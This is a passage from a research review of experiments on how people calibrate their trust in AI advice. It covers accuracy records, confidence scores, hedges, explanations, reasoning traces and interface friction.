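In a direct comparison, inertial updating with fitted thresholds best predicted 62% of participants, and the quasi-Bayesian rule best predicted the other 38%. People who thought the AI was more accurate updated more when it contradicted them, and people who were more confident in their own judgement updated less. There is no clear sign that the pattern is specific to AI. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that gave people the same advice under a human or an AI label, and found similar updating under both.

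The data give only weak support to Pescetelli and Yeung's proposal that confident people trust an adviser less after it disagrees with them. Participants who had just kept an extreme belief despite the AI's contrary advice changed their next answer 11% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. But people who seldom changed their answers in general did this more often, and most of the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for that.

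### What a good fit can establish

A model that predicts people well on new data can be useful even if its account of their thinking is wrong. The Beta model, for example, could help a robot estimate when its user's trust is falling. Fitted models can also rule out explanations, as with the age-judgement data, which show that people do not, on average, treat a recommendation as evidence of one fixed strength, however much they discount it.

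Identifying the process that produced the data is much harder. The contraction rule and simple inertial updating have the same average error, although the contraction rule predicts that almost everyone changes their answer, while inertial updating predicts no change when the AI agrees with a person. The large number of unchanged answers distinguishes the two models, but those answers have several possible explanations, as did the unchanged reports in the three-task experiment.

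An experiment with ten trials is too short to show with any confidence that a particular person weighs failures more heavily than successes. *The Belief Update Gate* compares 18 models on 656 ten-trial series of reported beliefs about an AI's accuracy. A model in which beliefs never change fit best most often, in 36% of the series. The researchers then simulated data from known models and checked how often their method identified the right one. It did so in 60% of cases when beliefs never changed, 48% when they changed only after strong enough evidence, and 40% when people reacted differently to successes and failures. For the other models they report, the rate was between 4% and 16%.

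Models that agree about a stable system may also disagree about one that improves. If a system with 70 successes and 30 failures is upgraded and then gives 20 right answers in a row, a Beta model with equal weights and a weak prior would raise the estimate of its accuracy from 70% to only 75%. A simple error-driven rule that moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome would raise it to 96%. The AI's accuracy stayed the same in all the experiments behind the trust models whose results are reported here, so a good fit to those data gives little reason to trust either prediction. Fitting both rules to experiments in which reliability changes, such as the colour-identification task by Holland and colleagues, would be a better test.

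## Interface experiments: showing outcomes and accuracy records

In many of the experiments described so far, people learned the right answer after each piece of advice, but ordinary users of AI often don't. An interface can help by showing how each piece of advice turned out (outcome feedback) or by stating how often the system has been right (an accuracy record). Either would improve calibration if it led people to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. If it raised reliance on every system, it would help only the people whose system was good.

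### Outcome feedback on a fairly accurate system

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with explanations of how a model reaches its predictions. The work first circulated in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. In two experiments with a total of 1,511 people, participants estimated the chance that each of 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw predictions for the same couples from a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their estimates. Some participants learned each couple's actual decision after revising. Some saw a bar chart of the factors behind the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

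Outcome feedback raised the weight on advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, but this effect was not reliable. Accuracy improved less than reliance did. Feedback reduced participants' errors by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance.

The gain was small partly because feedback pushed people to extremes. The share of estimates that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who went past the prediction may have been guessing the outcome rather than showing great trust in the model. They saw that each couple either wanted a second date or did not, so someone who saw the model predict 70% might have answered 100%.

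After moving toward a prediction that turned out worse than their own first estimate, people with feedback tended to give the model less weight on the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. People without feedback showed no such drop, since they couldn't know that the advice had made their estimate worse. A Bayesian would also rely on the model a little less after a bad result, but a single couple is weak evidence against a model that is better on average.

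Every participant worked with the same fairly good model, so the experiments can't show whether feedback would also have made people rely less on a bad one. Yu and colleagues (2019) varied the accuracy of a simple decision-support system. Over repeated interactions, people's trust approached the system's actual accuracy, rising for systems that were right more than 70% of the time and falling for less accurate ones. A chatbot's accuracy is harder to judge because it can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

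### Chatbots that are always right, half right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can calibrate their reliance on such a system. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

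The adviser was usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the researchers could count how often people switched to the adviser's answer.

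- Experiment 1 (123 students) showed participants the right answer after each conversation.
- Experiment 2 (128 students) gave no feedback.
- Experiment 3 (420 students) assigned feedback at random. It also replaced some conversations with a "hint", a single message that named an answer and gave no reasons.
- Experiment 4 (263 people recruited online) gave everyone feedback and compared LLM advisers with human ones.

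The fifth question also differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one the participant was very unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often people followed the adviser on the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence in own answer | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
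|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, LLM | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, LLM | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, LLM | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, LLM | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, LLM | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on an LLM that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the LLM's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the always-wrong LLM more often than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

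The 67% figure is evidence that people learned from the adviser's record, but everyone counted in it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Switching was still reasonable given what they knew. Across the study, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose someone's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and they start with a Beta(1, 1) prior on the adviser's accuracy. After four successes, they should expect the adviser to be right 83% of the time. If the two then disagree and their errors are independent, the adviser has an 80% chance of being right. After four failures, that chance would be 14%.

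In Experiment 1, 61% of people followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times, which can also make sense for someone who started with high expectations. A user with a Beta(8, 2) prior would still expect the adviser to be right 57% of the time after four failures, so they should follow it when they are almost guessing but not when they are nearly certain of their own answer. People may also keep high expectations for longer than they should. In three studies where people watched advisers predict a stock's performance, *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking* found that participants kept overestimating the advisers' accuracy despite repeated feedback. In its model, people start out optimistic and learn more from outcomes that fit their expectations.

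### Whether reliance starts high and only falls

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out relying heavily on LLMs and lose trust rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, participants followed the LLM in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, before it had an accuracy record. In Experiment 1, an LLM that was always wrong persuaded people in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For an LLM that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77% to 54%.

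A good record did sometimes raise reliance. In Experiment 3, people followed the always-right LLM 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the feedback also showed participants that two of their four confident answers were wrong, which may explain some of the gap. In Experiment 4, people followed the LLM 74% of the time in first conversations and 90% of the time after a perfect record, counting only conversations where the LLM was equally likely to be arguing for a right or a wrong answer. Other versions of that comparison gave weaker evidence.

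### Noticing errors without blaming the adviser

People without feedback could still recognise some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the LLM persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. True hints had no such advantage over false ones, so people seem to have detected errors from the reasoning. But when they rejected a false argument, they didn't become more sceptical of the adviser in the next conversation.

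Participants' opinions of the adviser were somewhat more sensitive to its accuracy than their behaviour was. In Experiment 2, they rated how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right LLM 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but followed both equally often. In Experiment 1, feedback made the errors obvious, but participants still could not tell why they had happened. Someone had instructed the always-wrong LLM to mislead them, but they thought this about as likely as the LLM being mistaken.

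All participants had read that "The advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. The warning's effect is unknown because there was no unwarned group for comparison, but 89% of people in Experiment 2 still followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times.

### Hints and human advisers

Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but people learned from the record of both. In Experiment 3, the odds that people would follow the LLM were about eight times as high when it had always been right as when it had always been wrong. For hints, the odds were about five times as high, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. People may just be learning how often a source is right, without needing to build a relationship with it.

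Across all conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an LLM and 65% of the time when it was a human. The human advisers were other participants, who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. The result therefore shows that a fluent, knowledgeable LLM is more persuasive than a layperson, but it provides little evidence about how people would choose between an LLM and an expert.

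Weak arguments could also explain why a good record helped the human advisers so little (51% against 45%). When people saw that an adviser was right but had given a poor explanation, they may have thought the adviser was lucky.

The experiments did not pay participants for right answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Few real chatbots are designed to argue for wrong answers. Mistakes are also rarer in ordinary use, so people would need more than four conversations to learn how often they happen.

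### Judging a system by whether it agrees

Interfaces often cannot show outcomes promptly, or at all. A long-term investment takes years to succeed or fail, and a college never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in such cases judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

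In the first experiment, 301 people made 30 predictions about speed daters with a model's help and never learned how accurate the model was. Earlier participants had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and most people gave the same answer. The researchers set the model to match the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but kept its accuracy at 70% in every group. For the last ten cases, which people found hard to predict, all three groups saw identical predictions from the model.

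People who had agreed with the model more often relied on it more in those last ten cases, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. The agreement rate misled them because their errors and the model's were not independent. On the first 20 cases, the majority's answers were right 70% of the time. The table shows how accurate the model would seem to someone who was also right 70% of the time and used the formula for inferring accuracy from agreement, which assumes independent errors.

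| Actual agreement with the participant | Accuracy the participant would infer | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 70% |
| 67% | 93% | 70% |
| 90% | 150% | 70% |

Participants could have learned the most from the model that disagreed with them most. Most participants were confidently wrong on six of the 20 cases, and this model was right on all six. The model that always matched the majority made every one of those errors. Judging the models by agreement therefore led people to prefer one that made the same mistakes they did.

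In the second experiment, with 466 people, a screen after the first 20 cases stated that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People's reliance on the model then depended on that figure and no longer on how often it had agreed with them. In a third experiment, disagreement on cases people were confident about reduced their reliance if they had also agreed with the model mostly on such cases. It had no effect if they had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about.

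Jones and colleagues removed this clue from their experiments. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant twice, and the participant's answers to those questions were right twice. In everyday use, a knowledgeable person might notice that a bad chatbot keeps contradicting things they know. People without feedback may therefore do better than Experiments 2 and 3 suggest, if their confident answers are usually right.

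### Stating an accuracy figure

A developer can also tell users how accurate a system was in tests before they use it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) examined how much such a figure still matters once people have seen the model make predictions, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions about speed daters with a model's help. Some read nothing about its accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large dataset. All saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed them their own score so far and the model's, which was 80%.

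Before they saw that screen, people who had been told the model's accuracy was 90% or 95% switched to its answer more often than people who had been told 60% or 70% or given no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

People who had expected 95% accuracy did not rely on the model less after learning that it had scored 80%. All groups agreed with it more often in the second half, probably because they had also seen their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model. People seem to have compared the model's score with their own rather than with its advertised accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest having people try a task on their own before they use a model, so that they know how good they are at it.

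Two more experiments varied the accuracy record that people saw halfway through. After seeing that the model had a perfect score, people relied more on a model with a stated accuracy of 90% than on one with 60%. After seeing a score of 55%, stated accuracy made no detectable difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used the same predictions for everyone in the second half. People who had seen the model score better in the first half switched to its answer more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

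Twenty cases can be enough to cast doubt on a system's stated accuracy but are too few to estimate its true accuracy precisely. A system that is right 95% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, so a user who sees that score has good reason to suspect the 95% figure doesn't apply to their cases. But a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with any true accuracy from about 56% to 94%. An interface that shows a short record as "80%" hides this uncertainty, and a few unlucky early cases could turn people away from a good system.

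Later experiments suggest that the effect of a stated figure depends on the adviser, the decision and the user:

- Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Stating accuracy increased the use of advice from all three, and people used more accurate sources more, whatever their type.
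- Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, had people estimate a house's value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report it on a loan application. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on a human estate agent in both cases. It increased reliance on an algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell, but not when they had to report the value to someone else.
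- He and Buijsman explained a loan-prediction system's accuracy with familiar analogies. These can make the figure easier to understand, but people still relied on the system too little, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability.

Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who must justify a decision focus more on the errors that an imperfect accuracy rate implies. Another possibility is that the rate had less room to increase reliance on the algorithm for reporting. Even without the rate, people relied on the algorithm more for reporting than for selling, apparently because they thought it would look objective.

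A stated accuracy figure should raise reliance only if it is higher than the user expected, which may be why stating one made little difference in the age-judgement experiment by Kovach and colleagues. Accuracy figures may still be among the more effective disclosures. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that both stated and observed accuracy generally affected trust more than the model's confidence score for each prediction.

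### How a correct accuracy figure can mislead

Yin and colleagues gave participants genuine accuracy figures. They had built four models that were right 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the time when tested on 500 speed daters. But on the 40 cases in the experiment, all four models made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time in each half.

An overall accuracy figure also averages over tasks. The assistant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of picture questions, or 60% overall. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on each task. If they saw only the overall figure, they would answer every question themselves and get 70% right. With a separate figure for each task, they would delegate only the picture questions and get 77% right overall.

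Even within one task, the test may contain easier cases than those users ask about. Suppose a system is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. On a test where 90% of the questions are easy, it scores 94%. If people answer most easy questions themselves, so that 80% of what they ask is hard, it will be right only 68% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult LLMs about things they don't already know, which makes such a gap likely.

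Accuracy figures also go out of date. A running total gives old cases full weight, as a user might, so it is slow to reflect an update that makes the system better or worse. Keeping a separate record for each version avoids this. After 250 cases, a new version that is right 90% of the time would show a score of about 90%, with a margin of error of 4 points.

### Task records, failure descriptions and update notices

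An interface could reduce these problems by showing a separate record for each task, describing the cases where the system tends to fail, or announcing when an update has changed its accuracy. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet conclusively tested whether information about a model and its performance helps users, or which users it helps. Later experiments by Lu and Yin, Jones and colleagues, and Cillo and colleagues tested outcome feedback or accuracy figures, but none tested the three more specific designs above.

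A record broken down by category helps only if users can tell which category a case belongs to. Some participants in the age-judgement experiment saw separate accuracy figures for people over and under 21, but the person's age group was what they were trying to work out. Chatbot users usually know whether they are asking for a translation or a calculation, so a record broken down by task would be easier to apply.

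Splitting a record also leaves fewer cases in each part. If a system has 200 checked answers spread evenly over ten tasks, each task has 20. If the system gets 16 of those 20 right, its true accuracy on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A useful record of rare but serious errors needs thousands of cases. An interface could show the number of cases next to each percentage, or combine similar tasks until each group has enough cases.

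A description of known failures could help users decide which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on questions about recent events, which make up a fifth of what people ask. On everything else it is right 87.5% of the time. A user who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question would get 80% right by always following the chatbot, but 84% if they knew about the weakness and used their own judgement only for recent events. They could not do this with just a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

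Such descriptions might also make people more tolerant of strange errors, if Dreyfuss and Raux are right that predictable errors bother people less. But a list of failures could discourage people from using a system that performs better than they do, especially if it doesn't show how often they would make mistakes themselves.

Reich and colleagues found that people favour algorithms that seem to be improving. An update notice saying that a system has "improved" might therefore raise reliance on it, whether or not the new version is better at the user's task. Some updates also make a system better overall but worse at something its users have learned to trust it with.

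Researchers could test update notices by randomly varying whether the system improves and whether users see a notice. A useful notice would help people follow more of the improved system's right answers without following more of its wrong ones. When the system had not improved, users who saw an accurate notice of this should rely on the system about as much as before.

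## Interface experiments: showing confidence, uncertainty and reasons

An accuracy record shows how often a system is right, but not which of its answers are wrong. An interface can also attach information to each answer, such as a confidence score, a phrase like "I'm not sure" or an explanation. This information improves calibration only if it makes people respond differently to right and wrong answers.

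If a display raises acceptance of the AI's right and wrong answers equally, it only makes people rely on the AI more. That can still improve decisions when the AI is much better than its users, but simply telling them to follow the AI would do the same.

### What a confidence score can add

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Scores can be accurate on average but useless for judging individual answers. If a system is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a score of 75%, the scores can't help anyone find its mistakes. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, a useful system tends to give higher scores to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

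Researchers measure how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models typically reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, which leaves many confident mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

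A low confidence score also helps little unless the user has a better alternative to the AI's answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they made their own prediction in each of 40 cases, then chose either that or a model's prediction as their final answer. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers picked cases that spread the model's confidence evenly between 50% and 100%. The model was right on 75% of these cases and participants on 65%.

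When people couldn't see the model's confidence scores, they chose its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the scores made them choose it more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. People therefore relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence, so a low score was not a good reason to prefer their own answer. High scores could change few decisions because people already agreed with the model in most of those cases. Someone who understood the scores but had no other way to tell when to trust their own judgement would have done best to follow the model every time.

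### Newer tests of numerical confidence

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, asking them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten. People working alone solved 25%, and people who saw the AI's answer solved between 54% and 61%, depending on what else the interface showed. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, at 60.5%, but with only 20 people in each group, the differences between displays could be due to chance. The displays also used two different AI systems, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

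Participants did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a computer would have got 69.5% right by accepting the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the participant's answer.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy in their fact-checking study was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. People gave too little weight to the predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement rather than underestimating the AI.

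If people give an accurate AI too little weight, exaggerating its confidence could improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research from 2022 in which presenting a model as more confident than it was made people's final answers more accurate. But exaggeration encourages people to follow the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, and it would worsen the decisions of anyone who is better at the task than the AI. The benefit might not last, since Li and Steyvers found that people who see outcomes learn to correct for an overconfident AI.

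The level at which uncertainty is marked also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Marking relations did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking, which would be risky because the AI's uncertainty estimates can be wrong.

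Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

### What language models know and what users think they know

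Most chatbots do not show a confidence score, so users have to judge confidence from the wording of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the confidence that the three models in the study assigned internally to their answers.

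The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but participants' estimates were only slightly better than guesses.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
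| A version of GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people would probably overestimate the models' accuracy by less in ordinary use.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and had them begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct rose with the stated certainty, as they should. They also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers than people who saw only the statement of certainty (AUC 0.54 against 0.57).

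To test whether wording that matched a model's internal confidence would help people, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two already matched. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing judgements, and people who always saw such wording might learn to use it even better.

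The matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right on 39% of those questions. Like the participants in the income experiment, they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one. A real user could look the question up or postpone the decision.

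### Hedging in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges in an experiment where 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

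| What participants saw | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 67% to 52%, without making them reject more right answers. Overall accuracy rose significantly, from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance.

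A hedge placed at random can prompt people to check an answer, even though it doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This checking exposed some of the errors, but random hedges would not help someone with no way to check.

People in the impersonal group took longer on questions with a hedged answer, averaging 2.2 minutes compared with 1.8 minutes on the others. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future than people who saw no hedges, with average ratings of 2.9 and 3.3 out of 5.

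Better-placed hedges would help more, but perhaps not much. In the first-person group, people answered correctly 93% of the time when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge, and 52% of the time when it gave a wrong answer with one. If the AI had hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, and people had reacted the same way, they would have got about 72% right, compared with about 71% for people with no AI. But people might pay more attention to hedges once they learned the hedges were reliable. The AI was also wrong half the time, much more often than current chatbots usually are. With a more accurate system, most randomly placed hedges would fall on right answers and waste the user's time.

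### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models had the same effect.

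But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easy. This is consistent with the checking rule described earlier, which implies that a check not worth five minutes of the user's time may be worth one minute. An explanation that only sounds convincing makes checking no easier and may lead people to think they don't need to check.

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues fit this account. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation raised their confidence.

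The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. Eighty people each answered ten questions selected by the researchers, with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right. "Errors corrected" means the participant rejected a wrong answer from the AI and found the right one.

| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
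|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| The answer and its probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| The answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and the group that saw them was the only one to do better than the AI alone. The explanations helped here but not with visual puzzles, perhaps because a written argument is fairly easy to compare with the text of a logic question. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

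### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge answers they mostly cannot check themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

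| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by just 4 points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences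 of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

Arguments on both sides are still the most promising of these displays when following a wrong answer would have serious consequences, because people accepted wrong answers least often with them. They may suit people who cannot solve a problem better than people who already know the answer. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 57% with both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, it was 80% with the answer alone and 62% with both sides. This second group was small, but an argument against a right answer could plausibly make a knowledgeable person doubt it.

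People were poor judges of which displays showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the full traces helpful for this only 57% of the time, but the one-sided arguments 83% of the time, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, so their doubts about a trace were a better guide to whether the answer was right than their trust in it.

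Links to sources are another way to make answers easier to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations that gave weak support could also raise trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

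### Showing what the algorithm does not know

An interface can list the information an algorithm uses instead of giving reasons for its advice. This matters when the user knows something the algorithm does not. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) argues that people handle such knowledge badly because they average the algorithm's forecast with their own, giving the algorithm much the same weight in every case.

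Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 200 units, but its forecast leaves out a promotion that the shop manager knows will add 60. She underestimates ordinary demand at 180, so her own forecast is 240. If she gives both forecasts equal weight, she settles on 220, when she should have added 60 to the algorithm's forecast to get 260. The next week has no promotion. The algorithm again forecasts 200 and she forecasts 180, so she settles on 190, when she should have kept the 200. By using the same weight each time, she relies on the algorithm too much when she has extra information and too little when she doesn't.

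Balakrishnan and colleagues had people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which increased their errors by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though they still could not see how it combined them. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast, which reduced errors by 34%.

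The list of inputs improved discrimination because it helped people see when to depart from the algorithm. It also addresses the double counting that Amin and colleagues warn about, since users who know what the algorithm has considered can avoid counting it again.

However, knowing what an algorithm lacks is useful only if the missing information matters. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the income model did not use marital status, which the participants could see themselves. Telling them this did not noticeably change their reliance or accuracy. The model without marital status was right 83% of the time in tests and the full model 84%, so people had little reason to treat it differently. Participants also had to choose between the model's answer and their own, whereas people forecasting demand could adjust a number.

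### Making users think before they rely

Some designs add friction by making the user do something before relying on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people answer before seeing the advice, ask for it or wait for it. These reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* likewise describes the benefit as requiring more effort. Coding agents that wait for the user to approve a plan add a similar step.

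Friction doesn't show users whether an answer is right, so its benefit depends on what they already know or can find out. If they know little, it may only make them reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced overreliance on language models but did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

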